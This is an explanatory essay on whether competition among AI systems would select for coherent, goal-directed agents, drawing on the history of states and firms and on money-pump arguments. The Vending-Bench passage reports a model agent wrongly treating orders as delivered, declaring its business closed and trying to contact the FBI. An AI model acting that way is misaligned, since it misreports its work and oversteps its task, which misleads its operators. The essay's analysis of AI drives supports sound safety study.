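# Whether competition among AI systems would select for coherent goal-directed behavior

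## What it means for competition to select for coherence

Selection occurs when some members of a population last longer or leave more copies than others, which changes the make-up of the population even if no single member changes. Biologists developed the idea for organisms, and economists later applied it to firms. AI systems are a newer case. Customers adopt some systems and ignore others, and developers build new ones on what worked in earlier ones. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list selection pressures as one of seven factors that could make large numbers of interacting AI systems dangerous.

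One conjecture is that competition selects for coherence because incoherent AI systems waste resources. An incoherent system might buy back what it sold yesterday, handle the same request differently each time, or lose track of a job halfway through. A rival without those faults does the same work with fewer resources. If customers and developers repeatedly keep the better system and drop the worse one, the systems still in use should eventually behave like unified agents, each pursuing a consistent set of goals, whether or not anybody set out to build them that way. Scholars of international politics have similarly claimed that rivalry forces states to act rationally.

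The opposing conjecture is that incoherence wastes resources, but this waste doesn't determine which systems survive. A wasteful system may have a rich owner, customers who are slow to switch, or rivals that waste just as much. If few systems fail outright, incoherent ones can persist as long as they have such protection. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by the research group AI Impacts, grants that some forces push systems toward coherence, but perhaps "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

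### Three senses of "coherent"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three properties.

Preference coherence means that an agent's choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes, so that no series of trades it accepts leaves it worse off by that ranking. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Such a person would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money, which is known as a money pump. The ideal of coherence is the expected-utility maximizer, an agent that gives each outcome a number and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average.

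Run-to-run consistency is a system's tendency to do the same thing when given the same task again. Software agents built on language models often lack it. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, begin by observing that an agent operating a desktop computer may complete a task once and fail on an identical second attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide consistency into three parts: whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, take similar paths, and use similar amounts of resources. On their outcome score, an agent that fails a task every time gets full marks for consistency, while one that succeeds exactly half the time gets zero.

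*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to a model's mistakes. It splits error into bias (the model leans toward a particular wrong answer) and variance (its answers scatter), and defines "error-incoherence" as the share of error that comes from variance. A finding about error-incoherence therefore doesn't show whether a model's preferences are circular.

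Long-task persistence is the ability to keep pursuing one objective through many steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested it by putting language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each step, such as emailing a supplier, setting a price or restocking, is easy, but it is hard to keep going over a long run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into an average net worth of about $2,218 over five runs, against $844 for the one human who tried. In its shortest run, though, the model treated orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, announced that the business had closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account. Such breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's working memory filled up.

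*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on running a network of 20 machines for 180 simulated days. Four of the five earned less than a simple program following fixed inventory rules. The score also depends on other skills, such as working out what customers want, so it isn't a pure measure of staying on task. Still, the agents did have some trouble staying on task. They handled their stock commitments badly and often failed to use feedback to make better decisions.

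A purchasing agent shows how the properties come apart. Suppose it buys coffee for an office from suppliers A, B and C.

- It prefers A to B on price, B to C on delivery time, and C to A on taste. It gives the same answers every time and keeps the office in coffee for years. It has run-to-run consistency and long-task persistence, but it would pay a small fee to move from A to C, another to move from C to B, and a third to get back to A.
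- It ranks every offer by total cost, and A and B happen to cost exactly the same, so it picks between them at random. All its choices fit one ranking and the coffee keeps coming, yet two runs of the same week produce different orders.
- It ranks offers by total cost and breaks ties the same way each time, but after a month it reliably forgets to check the storeroom. Any single comparison it makes is sound, and every run ends with an empty shelf.

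Put two of these faults into the same agent and only one kind of coherence is left.

### Goal-directed behavior

A standing order for ten kilos from A every Monday, in place of the agent, would have all three kinds of coherence. Its "choices" would fit a single ranking, it would repeat exactly, and it would run for as long as someone paid the bill. But it would lack goal-directed behavior, meaning behavior that reliably brings about certain outcomes and adjusts when circumstances change. If A went out of business or the office doubled in size, the order would stay the same and the coffee would run out.

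The conjecture's conclusion is about agents that pursue goals, but much of the argument for it is about consistent preferences. AI Impacts, following the AI researcher Rohin Shah, points out that any history of behavior is consistent with some ranking of outcomes, such as one that puts that exact history on top. Even an agent that lies on the floor and twitches can be perfectly coherent, so coherent preferences do not logically imply goal-directed behavior.

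AI Impacts nevertheless thinks the two will tend to rise together. A company that goes through three chief executives with three different plans gets less done than it would under any one of them. If an AI system already has an ordinary goal, such as making money or getting clicks, removing the contradictions in its preferences will probably leave it with roughly the same goal and make it waste less in pursuing it. This seems right for systems that start with such goals, but the argument rests on plausibility and doesn't include an estimate of how strong the effect is.

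Goal-directed behavior is also hard to measure, because an agent may miss a target for lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, so an unskilled agent that makes full use of its abilities is fully goal-directed. They first tested models on small pieces of a task, such as estimating a block's height from noisy measurements. They used the results to predict how well each model would do on the whole task, building towers, if it used its skills fully, then compared that prediction with its actual performance. Most of the models fell short, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

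Another approach, roughly the standing-order test, is to change an agent's surroundings and watch whether its behavior still follows the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an agent that passed part of this test. It coped with altered environments of equal difficulty but was sensitive to irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

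### What selection requires

Competition alone does not produce selection. Hammond and colleagues note that competitive pressure can exist where nothing is able to adapt. For example, ten identical agents bidding for the same coffee compete hard, but the next auction looks the same whichever one wins. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard list, selection also requires that members of the population vary, that their successors inherit some of the variation, and that the variation affects how well they survive or how often someone copies them. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a section of the AI Safety Book textbook, argues that AI development will probably meet all three conditions.

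Whether competition selects for coherence depends on the unit of selection, the thing that people keep, copy or drop. There are at least four candidates, including a model (a trained neural network) and an agent (a model plus the instructions, memory and tools that let it act).

| Unit | Variation | Inheritance | Survival or copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Instructions, tools, memory, choice of model | A user can duplicate the whole setup, notes included | Users renew it, clone it or switch it off |
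| Model | Size, training data, training method | Copies are exact; a successor may share data and methods | Developers run more copies of it or retire it |
| Developer | Strategy, staff, spending | Habits and code stay in the firm; rivals hire its people | Revenue and investment let it grow; without them it shrinks, closes or sells itself |
| Group of agents | Division of labor, rules for passing on work | Someone must reproduce the arrangement as a whole | A company extends the arrangement or breaks it up |

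Inheritance is the disputed condition. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that selection is routine in AI but that heritable variation is not naturally present, because many models are single, monolithic systems that cannot generate variants of themselves. This is correct for models considered individually. A copy of a model is identical to the original, so it adds no variation. A newly trained model does vary, but the people who train it decide how much it inherits from its predecessor.

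If AI systems come to design their own successors, the link could be even looser. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models offspring that may have little in common with their parents, while humans decide which lines receive computing power. In that model, average fitness (success at getting reproduced) need not rise, but it does climb to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of faithful copies. In other respects, AI inheritance is richer than biological inheritance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) examines what happens when descendants inherit improvements that their predecessors learned, which changes the speed of adaptation. An agent's notes on which suppliers deliver late are one such improvement, and a user can copy them to a thousand new agents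 in a second.

The choice of unit also matters because selection can act on agents or products without changing the models they run on. If a firm replaces its coffee-buying agent with one that has better instructions but runs on the same model, selection has acted on the agents and not the model. Similarly, a vendor might run an erratic model several times and combine the answers. Hägele and colleagues found that combining attempts makes errors less incoherent, so a customer could get a consistent service from a model that is no more consistent than before. Evidence that products are becoming coherent is therefore weak evidence about the models inside them. It also matters whether people set the selection criteria (breeder selection) or systems spread in an open environment without anyone choosing (ecosystem selection).

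### Three routes from competition to coherence

The simplest way competition could select for coherence is by eliminating less coherent systems. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, with gasoline stations on only one of the roads. Soon the only people still driving are on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight they never had. Firms that make losses disappear in the same way, whatever their managers were thinking. But Alchian noted that the survivors need only make positive profits, not the largest possible ones, and be better than their actual competitors. Elimination would likewise remove AI systems whose incoherence makes them uncompetitive, but if every rival is somewhat incoherent, it might stop before only fully coherent systems remain.

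Imitation can spread successful traits even when no competitor fails. Alchian observed that firms copy whatever successful firms appear to have in common, and he treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. But the copier has to know what caused the success. A firm that copies a rival's pricing gains nothing if the rival's advantage was its bookkeeping. Someone who copies a whole AI model doesn't need to know the cause, because the copy includes whatever made the model successful, along with all its faults.

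Anticipation means that designers build what they expect to win before any contest takes place. In Alchian's terms, such foresight is sufficient but not necessary. The conditions AI Impacts sets out for an agent reforming itself apply, with small changes, to its designers: they must be able to detect the incoherence, the likely losses must be large enough to matter, and they must want to fix it and have the means. AI Impacts adds that creators mostly want a system to share their preferences, so coherence may be a by-product. Benchmarks give designers a target. Backlund and Petersson worried that developers might optimize for their vending test and so advance the abilities it was meant to monitor.

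If competition selects for coherence mainly through anticipation, coherent systems could become common in an industry where almost nothing fails. A low failure rate would then not be evidence against the conjecture, and the arrival of coherent systems would not show that competition had eliminated the others.

### How hard selection works

Selection strength is how much a trait changes its bearer's rate of survival or copying in each round. Suppose customers renew 90 of every 100 coffee-buying agents that stay on task. Selection for persistence is weak if they renew 89 of every 100 that sometimes drift off task, and strong if they renew only 45. Turnover is how often members of the population are replaced, and it determines the number of rounds. A slight advantage that has almost no effect over five rounds can transform a population over hundreds.

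Buffering is anything that keeps a poor performer alive, such as wealth, protection, subsidy or loyal customers. The vending-machine simulation had a lot of it. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and went bankrupt only after failing to pay for ten consecutive days. An agent that bought and sold nothing could have paid the fee for 250 days, while the longest-lasting model only reached day 222. The simulation tested persistence well, but an agent could have passed it as a survival test by doing nothing.

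Luck also affects which competitors survive, most of all when populations are small and the differences between competitors are slight. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long-lived firm or a popular model may likewise owe its success to luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many competitors started.

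The evidence on the conjecture includes the history of states and firms, formal arguments and mathematical models, and staged competitions between programs. Researchers have also measured coherence in trained models, tracked which AI products and companies survive, and studied whether groups of agents come to act as a single agent.

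## What the record of states and firms shows about selection

States have competed for centuries, often violently, so their history is a long record of how competition affects them. The best-known argument that competition selects among states is in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), where the political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market.

### How rivalry is supposed to shape states

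Waltz makes two assumptions. No authority stands above states, so each has to protect itself, and every state wants to survive. He doesn't assume that states are any good at surviving. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, quotes him as writing that "The theory requires no assumptions of rationality." The argument instead goes like this:

1. Governments choose policies for all sorts of reasons, including ideology, habit and pressure at home.
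2. Some of these policies suit a world of armed rivals. The states that follow them gain power or at least keep it. Others lose wars, allies or territory, and a few disappear.
3. Governments notice who is winning and copy them. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other major continental powers and Japan adopted its military staff system. Britain and the United States didn't, and Waltz took this as a sign that they stood outside the immediate contest.
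4. Competitors therefore grow more alike, and some patterns keep coming back even if no government intends them. For example, states tend to join forces against whichever rival threatens to dominate.

*Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall, 2022) traces this reasoning to the economists Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman, although Waltz cites none of them in his book. Like Alchian's travelers who happened to take the road with gasoline stations, the leading states could look prudent even if their governments had found the right policies by luck. Waltz's theory therefore relies on elimination and imitation, not on governments anticipating which policies will work.

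For Mearsheimer, a rational state studies its surroundings, works out how rivals will respond, compares the costs and benefits of each strategy, and considers long-term effects. Rationality in this sense is closer to skillful goal-directed behavior than to preference coherence. A government that wanted to conquer a continent above all else, and ranked every outcome accordingly, could have coherent preferences and still be foolish by Waltz's standards. Even if Waltz is right, the history of states is only indirect evidence about whether competition removes vulnerability to money pumps.

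### The problem of reckless states

Mearsheimer objects that Waltz's theory has to allow for a great deal of foolish behavior. Waltz thinks it is self-defeating for a state to try to dominate its region, since the other great powers will unite to stop it. Yet Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all tried.

Mearsheimer argues that if states often act foolishly, the theory can't predict what any of them will do, and it will struggle to predict the results, which depend on what they do. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to balance effectively against Germany in the 1930s, and Hitler came close to knocking the Soviet Union out of the war in 1941. Mearsheimer also argues that irrational states change how rational ones behave, because a sensible state with reckless neighbors has good reason to build up far more power than it would otherwise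 need, and perhaps even to attack first.

In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Waltz (1996) conceded that a theory like his can explain what states do only when outside pressures dominate their internal disposition, "which seldom happens". He also said that international politics is best compared to a market of a few large firms. Under perfect competition, firms that fail to maximize profit go out of business, but a few large firms have room to maneuver, and economists can't say for certain what they will do. Anyone who cites Waltz to argue that competition will make each AI system rational is therefore claiming more than he did.

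The four attempts at domination that Mearsheimer cites all ended in defeat, the punishment Waltz would expect, so they don't show that selection was absent. Defeat removed the governments of France, Germany and Japan but left the states in place, and Germany tried again 25 years after its first attempt began. Selection was therefore harsh if its unit is the regime, but mild if its unit is the state. Mearsheimer also admits that nobody can quantify how much foolish behavior either kind of theory predicts, so a list of reckless states can't settle how strong selection was.

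### Which states die

Counting state deaths gives firmer evidence. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) uses this literature's definition, under which a state dies when it formally loses control over its foreign policy, so a state can die while its people, cities and language survive.

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) was the first systematic study of the rate and causes of these deaths. Fazal used event history analysis, which follows each state over time and estimates how its features change its risk of dying, given that it has survived so far. She tested whether being located between two rivals raised that risk, controlling for the state's power, its alliances and the changes that followed the Second World War.

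Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. (The term "buffer state" is unrelated to buffering, which keeps poor performers alive.) Each rival fears that the other will seize the state in the middle and gain an advantage. Neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so both have a reason to move first. The classic case is Poland, which Russia, Prussia and Austria divided among themselves in the late eighteenth century. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen add territorial disputes as another path to state death.

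Fazal's other two findings fit just as poorly with the idea that competition weeds out badly run states. Violent state death, meaning conquest and occupation, almost stopped after 1945. The link between power and survival was weak, although Waltz expects prudent states to protect their power.

These results suggest that states often die for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their decisions. A government can't move its country, and no other government can copy its location. Rendall cites an example from the legal scholar John Setear: Germany overran Belgium and Norway in the Second World War but not Switzerland or Sweden, and it is hard to believe that better diplomacy explains the difference. Still, Fazal controlled for power and alliances, and a state's judgment could have affected its chances of survival in ways that those two variables miss.

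The rate at which states die also limits how much selection could have achieved. Fazal begins *State Death*, a 2007 book on two centuries of invasion and occupation, by noting that about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. Spread evenly over 191 years, that is a risk of less than 0.4 percent a year for each country.

Suppose that half of all states are prudent and half are reckless, and that reckless states die twice as often, at 0.5 percent a year against 0.25 percent. If no state changes its behavior and no new ones appear, prudent states will make up 56 percent of the survivors after a century. If the yearly risks were 10 percent and 5 percent, the same shift would take less than five years. Even when one type of state dies twice as often as the other, selection changes the population slowly if deaths are rare.

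Rendall describes long quiet periods broken by waves of state deaths around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. Many states that fell in the same war fell for the same reason, so these deaths are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would be.

Fazal credits the decline in violent state deaths since 1945 largely to a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld, and warns that such deaths could become common again if American power or preferences changed. The norm buffers badly run states from selection along with well-run ones, and it can disappear for reasons unrelated to how well states are run. The harshness of selection among states has therefore depended on the rules of competition as well as its intensity.

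Lemke (2025) reaches similar conclusions in *How States Die*, using a broader definition of the state. It includes "territorial contenders", groups that control a populated territory without diplomatic recognition, such as Somaliland. He finds that a state's strength is unrelated to its death and that victories in conflict aren't associated with longer survival. In a review of the book, the political scientist Gleditsch reports that its data on contenders go back to 1810 and that defeat does raise the risk of death. Avoiding defeat thus seems to matter more for survival than winning, which resembles Alchian's point that survivors need only be good enough.

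According to Gleditsch, death rates since 1945 appear to have fallen even more for contenders than for recognized states. Gleditsch also says the findings fit the idea of an international society with rules better than they fit realism, Waltz's tradition. Lemke also counts as deaths some cases in which a contender replaces a government, which Gleditsch calls unconventional but possibly reasonable. Counting these cases shows how much the apparent death rate depends on what kind of entity is counted as dying.

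### Survival and rank

Waltz's defenders have a good reply to the low death rate of states. In a market with a few large firms, bankruptcies are rare, but firms still grow and shrink, and so do great powers. Selection could therefore determine which states become influential, even if almost none of them die.

Rendall accepts this reply but argues that it changes what selection favors. Surviving is easy enough that countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea manage it, but staying a great power is hard. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all lost that status and survived, while some stronger states collapsed. Waltz expected competition to favor states that look after their security, but Rendall thinks the states that reach the top are those that behave as if they wanted as much influence as possible, and that this often favors risky expansion. Napoleon and Bismarck did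 not maximize their countries' chances of survival, but each made his country the dominant power in Europe for a time.

He therefore redefines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. Influence includes being copied, and a trait can spread by imitation even when it ruins the state that had it first. For example, nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe. Germans then adopted nationalism, and the unified Germany that resulted eclipsed France.

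This reasoning risks being circular, since great powers are influential almost by definition. Rendall answers that fitness is a tendency rather than a result, so a fast gazelle is fitter than a slow one even if a lion happens to catch the fast one first. This works in principle, but there have been few great powers and only one history, so it is difficult to tell a general tendency from a run of luck.

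Rendall also argues that selection can favor different behavior at different levels. Competition between states favors expansion, but elections within a democracy favor politicians who keep the country safe, because citizens want safety. A democratic great power's behavior then depends on which kind of competition is stronger at the time.

### Firms fail more often

Firms close much more often than states die, so they should be a better test. But the economist Edith Penrose doubted in 1952 that selection among firms was strict. As Rendall recounts, she pointed out that nothing ensures that more firms will start up than the market can support, and that competition is rarely so intense that only the best-adapted firms survive.

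Later economists could check what the survivors had in common. Most data record a factory's sales in dollars, so a factory that charges high prices looks efficient even if it wastes materials and labor. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by using census data from 1977 to 1997 on American factories that made 11 nearly uniform products, including roasted coffee, ice and ready-mixed concrete. For these products they could separate prices from physical quantities, and so compare physical productivity (how much a factory made from its inputs) with revenue productivity (how much it earned from them).

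Efficient factories tended to charge less, so the revenue measure understated their efficiency. Separating efficiency from demand showed that both helped a factory survive, and that differences in demand mattered more. Selection favored profitability, and efficiency was only one source of it. For example, an inefficient concrete plant can stay open for years if nearby builders like dealing with it.

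The conjecture about AI rests on the claim that incoherence wastes resources. Waste did raise the risk of closure among these factories, which gives the conjecture some support. But customers could keep a wasteful producer in business even when its product was almost identical to its competitors'. Most AI products differ from one another far more than bags of ice do, so customers have more reasons to stay with an inefficient one.

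Management is closer to goal-directed behavior. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Bloom and Van Reenen surveyed 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers telephoned plant managers and scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as whether it set targets, tracked its progress and dealt with problems. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know the firms' financial performance.

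Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. But the survey also found a long tail of very badly managed firms. These firms were more common where competition was weak and where a founding family had handed control to the eldest son.

Of the evidence from states and firms, this comes closest to supporting the conjecture, since stronger competition went with fewer firms that failed to set goals and follow up on them. But this correlation doesn't show how competition had its effect. Badly run firms may have closed, or their managers may have worked harder for fear of closing. The tail of badly run firms also shows that such firms can last a long time if their owners don't demand better or their rivals don't put pressure on them.

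### Comparing states, firms and AI systems

The histories of states and firms suggest that four variables determine how competition affects a population: how often members are eliminated, how much buffering they have, how easily others can imitate them, and what success depends on.

| Variable | States | Firms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination rate | Very low, especially since 1945 | Much higher; closures are routine | Owners can switch off an agent or retire a model at will; a developer is harder to close |
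| Buffering | The norm against conquest; a safe location | Loyal customers, weak competition, patient owners | Investors' money, subsidies, customers' habits |
| Ease of imitation | Slow, because institutions are hard to copy | Products are easier to copy than good management | Exact for anyone with the model's files; partial for rivals who train on its outputs |
| What success depends on | Location for survival; power and ambition for rank | Profit, which depends on demand as well as efficiency | Whatever developers and customers choose by, such as price, usefulness or test scores |

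The analogy with states and firms is enough to show that competition does not always produce rational agents. Great powers kept making bids for domination that ended in ruin, and Bloom and Van Reenen found many badly managed firms. The analogy also shows that imitation and elimination are possible mechanisms of selection, since governments copied Prussia and factories closed because they were inefficient.

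The record of states and firms can't show how strong selection among AI systems will be, because that depends on values in the last column that history doesn't supply. The low death rate of states is no reason to expect the same of AI agents, which a customer can drop in an afternoon. The quick turnover of AI systems doesn't show that coherent ones are winning either, since a company may retire a model because it costs too much to run, or keep an erratic one because its staff are used to it.

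AI systems can be eliminated quickly and copied easily, so they could change much faster than states or firms have. But that would speed up the spread of whatever traits developers and customers select for. If customers want agents to behave consistently from run to run, agents will probably become more consistent. If customers mainly want a low price or a pleasant manner, those qualities will spread, and coherence will spread with them only if it helps produce them.

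## The argument that competition punishes incoherent agents

The main argument that coherence helps an agent compete is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one cent for any swap it likes. If it starts with A, a dealer can get it to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and collect a cent each time. The agent then has A again and three cents less. If it began with $10, it would have nothing left after 1,000 swaps.

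This shows that an agent can lose money, but not which agents survive. In the lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) distinguishes two ways economists complete the argument. Some say these trades will bankrupt anyone with circular preferences, so such people won't matter much in the economy. Others infer that circular preferences must be rare, because we rarely see people make such trades.

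Only the bankruptcy version of the argument is about selection. It requires that someone keep offering the trades and that the losses be large relative to the agent's earnings. An agent that earns its owner $5 a day and completes the cycle once daily loses 0.6 percent of its earnings. Whether that is enough to get it replaced depends on turnover, luck and how closely the owner checks the accounts.

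### From one agent to a population

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought this argument into AI safety. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that self-improving systems of almost any design will try to approximate rational economic behavior. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gives the example of someone with circular preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago, who wastes time and energy driving between them even if nobody is trying to exploit them. Other agents make the losses worse because they can profit from finding such flaws. Omohundro concludes that both markets and natural selection push agents toward rationality.

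But Omohundro also says that competitors only put pressure on the flaws they are currently exploiting. His prediction that advanced AI will approach full coherence relies instead on a system being able to examine and rewrite itself. Such a system would act as its own designer. It would consider every possible vulnerability in advance, including those no rival has found, and remove the ones that don't take too many resources to fix. His argument is therefore weaker support for the claim that competition alone produces coherent agents.

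*Agency and Coherence*, a short post that its author labels "spitballing", applies the argument to an imagined population of replicators, things that copy themselves. Each replicator has a random set of reflexes that turn one situation into another. Some have reflexes that undo each other, so they go in loops. Those that never undo their own work more often reach situations that help them reproduce, so they spread.

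Once coherent replicators are common, incoherent ones face more pressure. In lifeless surroundings, traps arise only by accident, but a coherent rival can seek out incoherent replicators and take their resources. The post adds that developers mostly train AI models without such rivals, so the models face weaker pressure toward coherence, although it could add up over enough training.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the effort of staying coherent might outweigh the benefit. Suppose one agent never makes a mistake and takes one unit of time per step, while another takes 0.99 units but makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps. If a single mistake loses the race, the faster agent wins whenever it makes none. Its chance of winning is 0.99 raised to the number of steps, which stays above half for up to 68 steps but falls to 13 percent over 200.

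So sloppy agents can win short contests and still lose long ones. The commenter adds that the calculation changes once a coherent agent can exploit the others, though such an agent has to evolve first. The mistakes in this example are also slips, which are more like failures to persist at long tasks than like circular preferences.

### Whether coherence predicts behavior

Shah's objection that any behavior fits some ranking of outcomes also applies to money pumps. An agent that pays three cents to get A back may like going around the cycle of trades. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, without being tricked by the airline.

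Grace nevertheless thinks the objection fails, for two reasons. First, the objection shows that coherence doesn't rule out any behavior, but coherence could still make some behavior much more likely. Second, even if an observer can invent a ranking that fits what an agent does, the agent is coherent only if the ranking fits the preferences it actually has.

Her example is a software assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $1 a week more than at the start and can't go to the morning classes. The assistant may have wanted this sequence. But if it wants a good membership and low bills, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then the assistant, its makers and its owner all have a reason to change how it chooses.

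Grace lists three ways this pressure could work: agents reform themselves, the processes that create agents make them more coherent, or coherent agents beat incoherent ones. She develops only self-reform, and says she expects the others to be similar but hasn't thought them through. The pressure evidently hasn't been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, although she warns that computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution that long.

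In a comment on Grace's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to have the internal preferences her argument needs. He compared expected utility to health points in a video game. Characters die when their points reach zero, and someone could prove theorems about why more points are better. Real people also die if they take enough damage, but that doesn't mean they have health points.

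Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, answered that a points system that helped doctors decide whom to treat first would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it would be useful for that, but said it would mislead anyone trying to build an artificial liver. This seems right, and the conjecture about competition is mostly like the doctors' problem, because predicting which agents lose resources doesn't require a full theory of how they work inside.

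Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood which claim he was disputing. He accepted the argument for agents that already care about fairly simple things, but disputed the claim that a system must care about something just because it is intelligent. Grace then distinguished weakly having goals (some drive toward something, at least sometimes) from strongly having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). They agreed that coherence pressure can turn weak goals into strong ones, but neither knew how powerful that pressure is.

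Under competition, customers and rivals respond to what an agent gains and spends, whatever it prefers. An agent that enjoys going around the cycle is coherent, yet it loses the same three cents as a confused one. An agent with circular preferences about things that nobody trades loses nothing. So competition selects against waste, and it favors coherent preferences only where incoherence causes waste. Grace notes in passing that even in systems without anything like preferences, competition probably favors consistently valuing the resources needed for survival.

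### Agents with incomplete preferences

Avoiding circular preferences isn't enough to make an agent an expected-utility maximizer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the standard result, says that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that the theorem doesn't mention exploitation. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid choosing strategies that are worse by their own preferences.

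Thornley's case depends on completeness, one of the four conditions. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. He says there is another possibility, a preferential gap, which can be distinguished from indifference by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

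A gap can leave an agent open to exploitation. Suppose a coffee-buying agent has a gap between supplier A, which delivers quickly, and supplier B, whose coffee tastes better. A $1 difference in price wouldn't make it prefer either one. The agent might switch from A to B, then later switch back to A and pay a $1 handling fee. It would then have its original supplier and one dollar less.

But the agent can avoid this by following a simple policy: never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having turned down A, it refuses A with a fee and stays with B. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred A with a fee to B. Thornley argues that the policy blocks every money pump of this kind. He also shows that an agent can follow it without ever acting against its preferences, provided that three things hold:

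- Its strict preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- It knows in advance which trades it will face.
- It can predict its later choices and take them into account in earlier ones.

The policy doesn't help the agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because its strict preferences aren't transitive. But Thornley notes that the most careful money-pump arguments for the other three conditions, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness. They therefore don't apply to agents with gaps in their preferences.

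Critics have replied that this replaces one assumption about preferences with several about foresight, and that an agent with a single small gap behaves almost like an expected-utility maximizer. But an agent can have many gaps, and its behavior may then be very different from a maximizer's.

The criticism about foresight matters more for competition. Thornley says that if an agent loses out because it couldn't foresee the trades, we can blame its knowledge or reasoning instead of its preferences. That is a fair philosophical point, but the agent has lost the dollar either way. Real purchasing agents don't know next week's offers. The policy also requires a record of what the agent has turned down, and some agents start each session with no memory.

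Still, Thornley's argument weakens the conjecture. Competition could remove every agent that rivals can exploit and leave many that aren't expected-utility maximizers.

### What happens when exploiters compete

So far the agent has faced a single dealer. Suppose another dealer notices it paying a cent per swap and offers the same swaps for half a cent. The first dealer cuts its price to a quarter of a cent, and so on. If the swaps cost the dealers nothing, the price falls to zero. The agent's preferences are still circular, and it still goes from A to C to B and back to A, but it keeps all its money.

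Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that no consumer in a competitive equilibrium takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. In such an equilibrium, supply equals demand and every consumer does what seems best to her at the going prices. Consumers can have any beliefs about their own future behavior, right or wrong, but their preferences must be time-separable, meaning that the value of a whole plan is the sum of separate values for each period.

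In Laibson's example, a consumer called Naif has 3 units of goods for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. On the first day, she values a plan at ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃), where *c* is the amount for each day and the logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. She gives the last two days equal weight. She doesn't foresee that on the second day she will value what is left at ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃ instead.

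| Naif's goods for days 1, 2 and 3 | One exploiter | Competing exploiters |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

Naif is happy with each trade when she makes it, but when there is only one exploiter, she ends up with less for every day, and the exploiter keeps about a third of a unit out of her original six. When exploiters compete, she moves half a unit from the second day to the third, changes her mind, and moves it back at the same rate.

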